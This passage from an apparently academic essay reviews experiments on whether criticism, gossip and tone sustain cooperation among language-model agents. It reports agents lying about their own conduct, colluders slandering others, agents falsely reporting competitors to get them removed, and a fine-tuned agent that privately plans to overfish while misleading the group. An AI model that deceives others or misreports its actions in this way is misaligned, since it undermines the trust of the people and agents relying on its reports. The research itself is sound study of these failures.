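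Groups of chat models cooperated in 87 per cent of encounters on average and groups of reasoning models in 85 per cent, even though the chat models mostly reported refusals in a neutral tone. This is only weak evidence against the idea that harshness is necessary, because the comparison is between different models and one of the chat models needed hardly any incentive to give.

In the game where both partners chose at once, reasoning models responded to a defection with one of the three negative tones only 42.6 per cent of the time, and chat models 38.2 per cent. The other messages were neutral or praising. Perhaps the model writing the message had often defected too, and had little to gain by condemning its own choice.

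Some messages were plainly false, although nobody had set these agents up to lie. A Gemini agent thanked Jack for cooperating when he had given nothing. A Qwen agent reported that Jack had defected when he had in fact given, strongly condemned the supposed defection and advised others to withhold help. The Qwen agent had no evident motive for slander, such as envy, and it worded its false message as confidently as an accurate one. A reader who took a confident, angry tone as a sign of truth would have punished Jack wrongly.

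### A constant defector and two liars

In the example of Luke's complaint about Max, the experimenters had set up the agent Max to refuse every time and say nothing. Luke's agent said it chose criticism to deter future defection. Max could not be deterred, so the criticism could at best affect how others treated Max or warn them against doing the same.

It does seem to have affected how the agents treated Max, the constant defector. They gave to Max less often over 30 interactions than over 8, as its refusals accumulated and reports of them spread. The agents contained Max by withholding help but did not reform it, and this test could not have shown whether criticism can reform a defector.

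A better test would be whether ordinary agents give at the next opportunity after refusing once and being criticised. They would have a material reason to change only if the others might eventually forgive them, as in Ali and Miller's model. The main results are better evidence that criticism can deter, because agents gave when they expected a report and refused when they did not.

The second attack used two colluders who always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the eight models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. In conference slides, Zhu, the paper's lead author, calls this effective ostracism. The result suggests that ordinary agents kept helping one another and mostly refused the colluders. But the ordinary agents could still have earned much less than they would have without the colluders, so the gap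 does not measure how much harm the lies did.

The paper attributes this resilience to agents that compared public reports with one another and with their own experience. If no pair meets twice, that experience is less useful, because a donor has never dealt with its current partner. But it can still expose a liar. An agent that gave to a colluder and then read the colluder's report that the agent had refused would know the colluder lied, and could distrust whatever the colluder said about others.

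### Letting the accused reply

People who face criticism usually tell their own side, so a further test let donors publish reports of their own conduct alongside the recipient's message. Donors run by DeepSeek Reasoner gave every time and always told the truth. Those run by o4-mini gave 94 per cent of the time and told the truth in 97 per cent of rounds.

Three other models did much worse. When donors could report on themselves, LLaMA's cooperation rate fell from 94 to 15 per cent and Kimi's from 73 to 22. Qwen's donors never gave and were truthful only 36 per cent of the time. One Qwen donor refused to give in the first round but claimed to have given, although it expected the recipient to contradict it. It reasoned that later agents might not know whom to believe because there was no earlier record.

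*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* presents this test as a sign of robustness, which is fair for five of the models. For the other three, letting donors deny the charge seems to have undone most of what criticism had achieved. But honest donors also need to be able to deny charges, since the Qwen agent's false report about Jack would otherwise have gone unanswered.

### One bit in place of a message

To find out what the language contributed, the experimenters had recipients send only a 1 or a 0 instead of words. In some groups, the agents had no agreed meaning for either digit. In others, they all knew that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a negative one. The table again gives the percentage of encounters in which the donor gave.

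| | Written message | Digit with agreed meaning | Digit without agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| Average | 86 | 77 | 43 |

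Averaged over the same models, cooperation without any signal was between 5 and 6 per cent, so an agreed digit produced most of the improvement. Four models did about as well with the digit as with written messages, or slightly better. The other four did worse, by between 13 and 33 points, and the paper concludes that digits cannot fully replace language. But with only five groups per condition, none of those four gaps is much larger than its standard error, so each could easily be due to chance. Since all four go the same way, language may well help weaker models more than digits do, but the experiment does not establish this.

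Losing an agreed meaning did far more damage. One o4-mini donor refused to give because, with no convention, it could not count on any reward. Its recipient still sent a 0 to mark the refusal, as if the meaning were obvious. Both agents ran on the same model and would probably have read the digit the same way, but the donor could not rely on that. Words like "selfish" avoid this problem because agents have already learned their meanings from human writing, which gives them the shared language that Farrell and Rabin assume among people.

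None of this isolates the effect of tone. Replacing a message with a digit removes the tone, but also the wording, the reasons and any mention of past conduct. The digit still conveys a judgement, because the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. To test tone alone, experimenters could give every agent the same factual sentence, such as "Max gave Luke nothing", add an expression of contempt in half the groups, and compare how much the two halves cooperate.

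### Reasoning models that free ride

A year earlier, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seemed to show that reasoning makes language models worse at cooperating. In its experiment, seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds with material sanctions and no messages. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and joined one of two institutions. Each institution multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among them. In one institution, members also received 20 tokens to spend on sanctions. Each token spent either added one token to another member's payoff or removed three.

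The four older-style models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents free rode. The experimenters defined free riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free rode 69 per cent of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and free rode 51 per cent of the time. Human players in the experiment this one was based on contributed 18.3.

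The paper's title is too sweeping, however. The experimenters also tested a third reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. It never free rode at medium effort, but at the highest effort 30 per cent of its agents' contributions counted as free riding. Those agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. They also punished more, relative to rewarding, than agents running any other model, so fines probably consumed much of what they gained from contributing.

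The second-order free-rider problem arises here too. If all seven agents join the institution with sanctions, an agent that contributes nothing gains 20 − 20 × 1.6/7, or about 15.4 tokens. A punisher would have to spend six tokens to make that unprofitable, and the five other agents would share the benefit without spending anything.

The two games reward different behaviour, which may explain why these results differ from DeepSeek Reasoner's perfect cooperation in the donation game. A donor who refuses to help a defector saves a unit, whereas an agent that fines a free rider loses tokens. A bad report also stays attached to a defector's name in the donation game, but Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers every round, so free riders had no reputation to protect. When donors in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* could not expect a report, all four reasoning models refused to help every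 time, free riding even more than o1-mini did.

The simplest explanation of both sets of results is that reasoning models cooperate when they can tell that it benefits them. By contrast, GPT-4o Mini, the only model in both experiments, is not a reasoning model. It never free rode in the public goods game, and in the donation game it gave almost every time, even when it could gain nothing by giving.

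This explanation is plausible but untested, because no reasoning model took part in both experiments. The instructions also differed. The donors were told to maximise their own payoffs, while Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately suggested no goal, so the o1-mini agents free rode without being told to be selfish. Running the same models in the public goods game with fixed names and public messages would show whether criticism can restrain them there too.

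### A voted norm and a one-word channel

Gupta and colleagues combined material sanctions with an explicit norm. Their agents harvest from a shared stock that regenerates, and the community collapses if the stock runs too low or an agent starves. Agents can pay to punish another agent by reducing its wealth. Each round, they also propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them, and everyone sees the winning rule. They get no table of payoffs, so they have to learn from experience what overharvesting does.

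Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms. The setup resembles the groups in *Punish and Voice* that had both fines and messages. It can show that stated norms and fines work together, but it does not test criticism because the agents have no separate way to praise or scold anyone.

According to *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, Madmoun and Lahlou raised cooperation among language-model agents from 0 to 96.7 per cent with a one-word communication channel. The effect is as large as any in the donation game, but it concerns coordination rather than sanctions. An agent that is willing to cooperate if the others do may need only a word from them, and no agent has to judge another's behaviour.

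## Is a negative tone a cost to an artificial agent?

Whether a harsh message is a cost to an agent depends on what "cost" means. The message may lower the agent's payoff, as when other donors read it and stop giving. It may change the agent's choices without changing its payoff, just as some of the Stockholm students gave away more money because a stranger could write to them. Or it may be unpleasant for the agent, as Ben's contempt is for Anna.

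Experimenters can measure an agent's lost payoff by adding up its units, and they can test whether harsh words change its choices by comparing agents that expect them with agents that do not. Neither measurement shows whether the agent feels anything. A thermostat turns the heating off at 20 degrees, but that is not evidence that it dislikes warmth. People's choices are better evidence of their feelings, because people are built alike and can tell one another what they feel. A language model can also write that a remark hurt, but it learned to write from people who write such things, so it might write this whether or not it felt hurt.

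The amount δ that a player would give up to avoid one point of disapproval describes only the player's choices. An agent that felt nothing could therefore have a δ of 0.5, and criticism could deter it.

### Agents trained only on reward

To an agent that knows no language and learns by trial and error to raise its score in a game, the word "selfish" is only a pattern in its input. If the agent tends to lose points soon after the word appears, training can teach it to avoid whatever prompts the word. If no loss follows, the agent has no reason to respond unless its designer adds a penalty for disapproval to its reward.

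Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) designed agents of this kind in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In one game, agents eat berries, which grow faster when more of them are the same colour. Replanting berries takes time away from eating, so each agent does better if the others do the replanting. In the other game, agents must clean up one of two kinds of pollution before apples will grow. An agent disapproves of another by "zapping" it. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the target from the game for another 25 steps.

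Each agent also has a classifier, a small neural network that learns from the public record of zaps to predict whether the group would punish what another agent is doing. An agent that zaps another agent receives a bonus if its classifier puts the probability of punishment at 0.5 or more. Otherwise it receives a penalty, which in the main experiments was twice as large as the bonus.

Groups of these agents earned more in both games than groups without the classifier. They did not zap one another less, so they must have chosen their targets differently. The bonus reduces the second-order free-rider problem, because an agent's own reward function rewards it for punishing, but it doesn't guarantee a good norm. No agent preferred blue berries, yet some groups settled on planting blue. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that if agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish those that do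 not plant, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved.

The bonus gives agents a reason to enforce the norm, but they comply because they lose time and points when zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues compare a zap to a car horn, which drivers dislike mostly because they know what it means. Their agents don't know what a horn means, so one that only made a noise would affect them only if it tended to come before a zap.

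A designer who wanted agents to respond to disapproval itself could subtract δ from their reward for each point of disapproval. In the four-player public goods game, a δ of 0.5 could then make an agent contribute everything, as it could a person. But if four competing firms each supplied one agent, an agent with a δ of 0 would still earn 12 units more by contributing nothing. Each firm would therefore want the others to build sensitive agents while it built an insensitive one, so the designers would face a free-rider problem of their own.

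### What language models learn from people

Language models learn from human writing, in which people accused of selfishness often apologise, make excuses or behave better. Developers then train many of these models on human ratings, which makes them more likely to give replies that people approve of. Either kind of training could lead a model to change its choices after criticism, even when the criticism has no other consequences.

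Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, use training on approval to explain GPT-4.1's behavior in a public goods game. Ten agents played for ten rounds, and each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every agent. In some groups the agents saw each other's contributions, and in others they saw only the average. Some groups also included one or two programmed agents that always contributed everything.

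In the baseline condition, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about three percentage points a round. Making individual contributions visible was enough to stop this decline. When contributions were visible and two of the ten agents always gave everything, GPT-4.1 contributed more than it expected from the others. When every agent later played a single round with nine strangers, GPT-4.1 mostly contributed very little, while Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous.

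Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-4.1 cooperated because it was being watched, and that training on human approval had taught it to do so. This is plausible, but the experiment included no model without such training for comparison. When contributions are visible, agents also learn about one another and have a material reason to cooperate while more rounds remain. The GPT-4.1 agents from groups with both visible contributions and two constant contributors went on giving more among strangers, which counts against the claim that they cooperated only when watched. Nobody in the game criticised anybody, so the experiment can show at most that an audience matters.

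Criticism can also affect a model through later training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that train models on written critiques, and some of these methods reduce a verbal judgement to a single number. If developers turn an angry comment into a low score, the comment lowers the model's reward and works more like a fine than a rebuke. But most remarks between agents are never used in training, and an agent that keeps no memory between tasks will start the next one unaffected by earlier criticism. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, argues for this reason that sanctions on agents cannot rely on deterrence alone, and adds technical measures such as suspending an agent's privileges.

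### Rude questions and harsh feedback

Most studies of tone and language models vary how politely a user asks a question and count the correct answers. The differences are small. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times and got 88.7 per cent right after polite prompts and 89.0 per cent after rude ones. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts, also by a small margin.

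*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found a slight tendency in the other direction among GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Very rude prompts led to lower accuracy than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 36 independent comparisons would provide, because the same very rude prompts are used in two comparisons for each model and task. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

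Tone can affect how much a model writes even where it barely affects accuracy. GPT-4o used about 12 per cent fewer tokens after rude prompts than after polite ones. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) had models judge how relevant search results were, and one reasoning model used 120 per cent more reasoning tokens after rude prompts than after neutral ones. But the rude prompts in that study also changed the instructions about how much effort to put into explanations, so tone may not have been the cause.

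None of these experiments tested criticism, because the users were rude before the model had done anything. A model that answers a multiple-choice question also has nothing to gain by defecting. If an insult leaves its accuracy unchanged, that is weak evidence about whether the prospect of an insult would stop it from free riding.

In the experiments in *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a sentence, another evaluates the translation, and the translator then revises it. Before the revision, a third model rewrites the evaluation in a positive, neutral or negative tone while keeping the score, the main issue and the recommendation the same. This is almost exactly the control that the gossip experiments lacked, though a translator has no conflict of interest with its critic.

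Their main result is that, when the score and recommendation were the same, brief feedback led to better translations than long feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair. On a 100-point quality scale, translations averaged 83.5 before revision, 83.3 after brief feedback and 80.7 after long feedback. A comparison of tones therefore has to keep message length fixed too, since a rebuke that added three angry sentences to a plain report might do worse only because it was longer.

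Mentioning an offence may make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, all six models became more likely to write the same call again. They reproduced it exactly on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of this happened because the call was in the transcript, and the meaning of the error message had little effect. Perhaps telling a small model "you kept all 20 tokens" would also make it more likely to keep them again, however stern the wording. Nobody seems to have tested this in a public goods game.

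### Apologies from an agent that overfishes

An agent may reply to criticism without changing its behavior much. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described people as using AI mainly to exploit others. They then put one copy in a simulated fishery with four ordinary agents. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's harvest doubled, up to that limit. If each of the five agents took 10 tons a month, the stock returned to 100 tons.

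Groups of five ordinary agents always lasted the full 12 months, but none of the 15 groups with a specially trained agent did, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. The specially trained agent took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and when it promised to keep to a limit, it exceeded that limit 82 per cent of the time. In one run it took 30 tons, agreed to 10 when the others objected, and then privately planned to take 12 because such a small excess "can be easily explained away". It told the others that it hadn't meant to throw things off balance.

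The objections in that run may have had some effect, since the agent's catch fell from 30 tons to 12, or from 30 to 20 per cent of the stock. But the group's limit of 10 tons each was too high. After the first month only 30 tons remained, which grew to 60. To keep the stock at 60, each of the five agents could take only 6 tons. If they had all kept to the limit of 10, they would have taken 50 of the 60 tons. Enforcing a norm through criticism helps only if the norm is a good one, and these agents had not adjusted theirs to the smaller stock.

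Kumar and colleagues also looked for something like emotion inside their models. In a separate game, an agent decided how much of $10 to send to another player, who could return some of it. The researchers strengthened or weakened internal patterns associated with negative emotion while the agent decided. Moderate changes altered the amount it sent by at most $0.13, though larger ones altered it more. Such methods can show whether a pattern influences a choice, which observing behaviour alone cannot. They leave open whether the model feels anything when the pattern is active.

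### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports a similar failure of social pressure. A single greedy outsider emptied a shared fishery in two to three rounds, even though the other agents could object. When a majority could vote to return the outsider's catch to the lake immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight random seeds. Ejecting the outsider or delaying the return worked less well.

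In a lake like Kumar and colleagues', four agents might take 10 tons each and the outsider the remaining 60. If the group returns the 60 tons immediately, the fish double and fill the lake again. If it returns them after the fish would have bred, the lake holds only 60 tons. If it only ejects the outsider, the lake stays empty. Like the compensation that Enga village courts order, a returned catch repairs the damage, whether or not the offender cares what anyone thinks.

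Only two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, restrained the outsider even partly by conversation alone, which the paper attributes to their social responsiveness. If the same model ran both the outsider and its critics, the outsider may have been unusually willing to listen. If a different model ran the outsider, the critics may have been unusually persuasive. Experimenters could separate these explanations by pairing every model as critic with every model as outsider. Even then, the restraint might not come from rebukes, because a conversation can also contain warnings, bargains and explanations of how fish breed.

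### Acting on reports

A vote about a visible catch is hard to abuse because everyone can see who took what. When offences are less visible, agents have to rely on one another's reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied such reports in a fishery and in two markets where agents competed to write popular social media posts or chatbot replies. Half the agents were ordinary, and the rest had either been trained on bad advice and insecure code or been told to win at all costs.

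The simplest rule removed an agent from the game after one report. In both markets, agents trained on bad advice and insecure code falsely reported competitors to get rid of them, though nobody had trained them to do this. Ordinary agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, these agents' reports were mostly accurate, presumably because they also lost fish when others took too much. But when the bad agents were told to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the participants within three rounds.

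Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable remedy combines checking with a reliability score for each reporter. An agent's score is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that a checker has confirmed, f the number the checker has rejected, and k a penalty factor. The scores of everyone who reports a given agent add up, and the system checks the accusation only when the total reaches 2/3. A new reporter starts at exactly 2/3, so its first report is enough.

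Each false report counts more heavily against a reporter than the one before. With k = 3, a reporter with two confirmed and two rejected reports has a score of 4/14, or about 0.29. After ten of each, its score is 12/178, or about 0.07, and it would take ten reporters like it to trigger a check. If false and true reports counted equally, the same reporter would have a score of 0.52, and two like it could trigger a check.

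This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. A harsher rule, which removed anyone whose report the checker rejected, did best in several cases but did worse than random removal in one, because ordinary agents sometimes made honest mistakes. The method also addresses Carla's difficulty, that she stops checking when lies become rare, because the system can use agents' reputations for honesty to choose whose reports to check first.

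A furious report counts the same as a dry one, and the penalty works on agents that are indifferent to criticism. But Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents each method removed, and did not test whether the prospect of a report made agents behave better. Removal is also a severe penalty for an innocent agent, which loses all its later rewards, whereas it would lose only one round's fish if its catch were wrongly returned to the lake. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that researchers should test whether sanctions among agents are proportional and reversible, as well as whether they raise cooperation.

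### An experiment that would isolate tone

One could test whether tone matters by running the donation game again with messages written by a program. Suppose Max refuses to give to Luke. In some groups, the program writes, "Max gave Luke nothing. Donors here are expected to give, and people object when they don't." In a second set of groups, the message is the same length, but an expression of contempt for Max replaces neutral filler. A third set gets no message after a refusal. All agents read the norm beforehand and know what kind of message, if any, will follow a refusal. Every group gets the same message after a gift, so only the criticism differs.

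The experimenters would then vary who reads the message and whether the donor knows that this is the last round. Since no pair meets twice, a message that only the donor reads has no material consequences. The three views make these predictions:

| | Words announce consequences | Disapproval is itself a cost | Words state the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the donor reads it, more rounds follow | Donors refuse, whatever the tone | Donors give more if they expect contempt | Either message helps slightly as a reminder |
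| Everyone reads it, more rounds follow | Donors may give, equally with either tone | Contempt raises giving, and more than in private | Either message helps more, because donors expect others to comply |
| Only the donor reads it, last round | Donors refuse, whatever the tone | Donors give more if they expect contempt | Either message helps slightly as a reminder |
| Everyone reads it, last round | Donors refuse, whatever the tone | Contempt raises giving, and more than in private | Either message helps slightly as a reminder |

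The private message in a last round is the most useful test, because only the view that disapproval is a cost predicts that a contemptuous message will work better than a plain one. This prediction applies only to agents that respond to being told of disapproval or that take contempt as a sign of a lower opinion.

The test would need a much larger sample than the five groups per model in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Experimenters would need about 390 independent decisions with each message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in giving from 50 to 60 per cent. They would have to vary the names, wording and story, because a model may give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt.

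Experimenters should also run the test with and without an instruction to maximise payoffs, since an agent that follows it will ignore contempt in a last round. Without the instruction, an agent may take the contempt as a hint about what the experimenters want. It would then give more because it had guessed the purpose of the test, even though the harsh words did it no harm.

One could reduce this problem by giving the agent a choice that doesn't involve cooperation. The agent would pick one of two buttons, neither of which affects anyone else. One pays 10 units and brings a neutral message, while the other pays somewhat more and brings an insult. No norm applies to the choice, so an agent that turns down the extra pay is probably avoiding the insult. Raising the pay until the agent switches would show how much it would give up to avoid the insult, much as Schmidt and colleagues asked people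 what they would pay to avoid a message. If that amount were above 1 unit, and an insult about greed had the same effect as one about a button, the agent should also donate in the donation game, where donating costs 1 unit.
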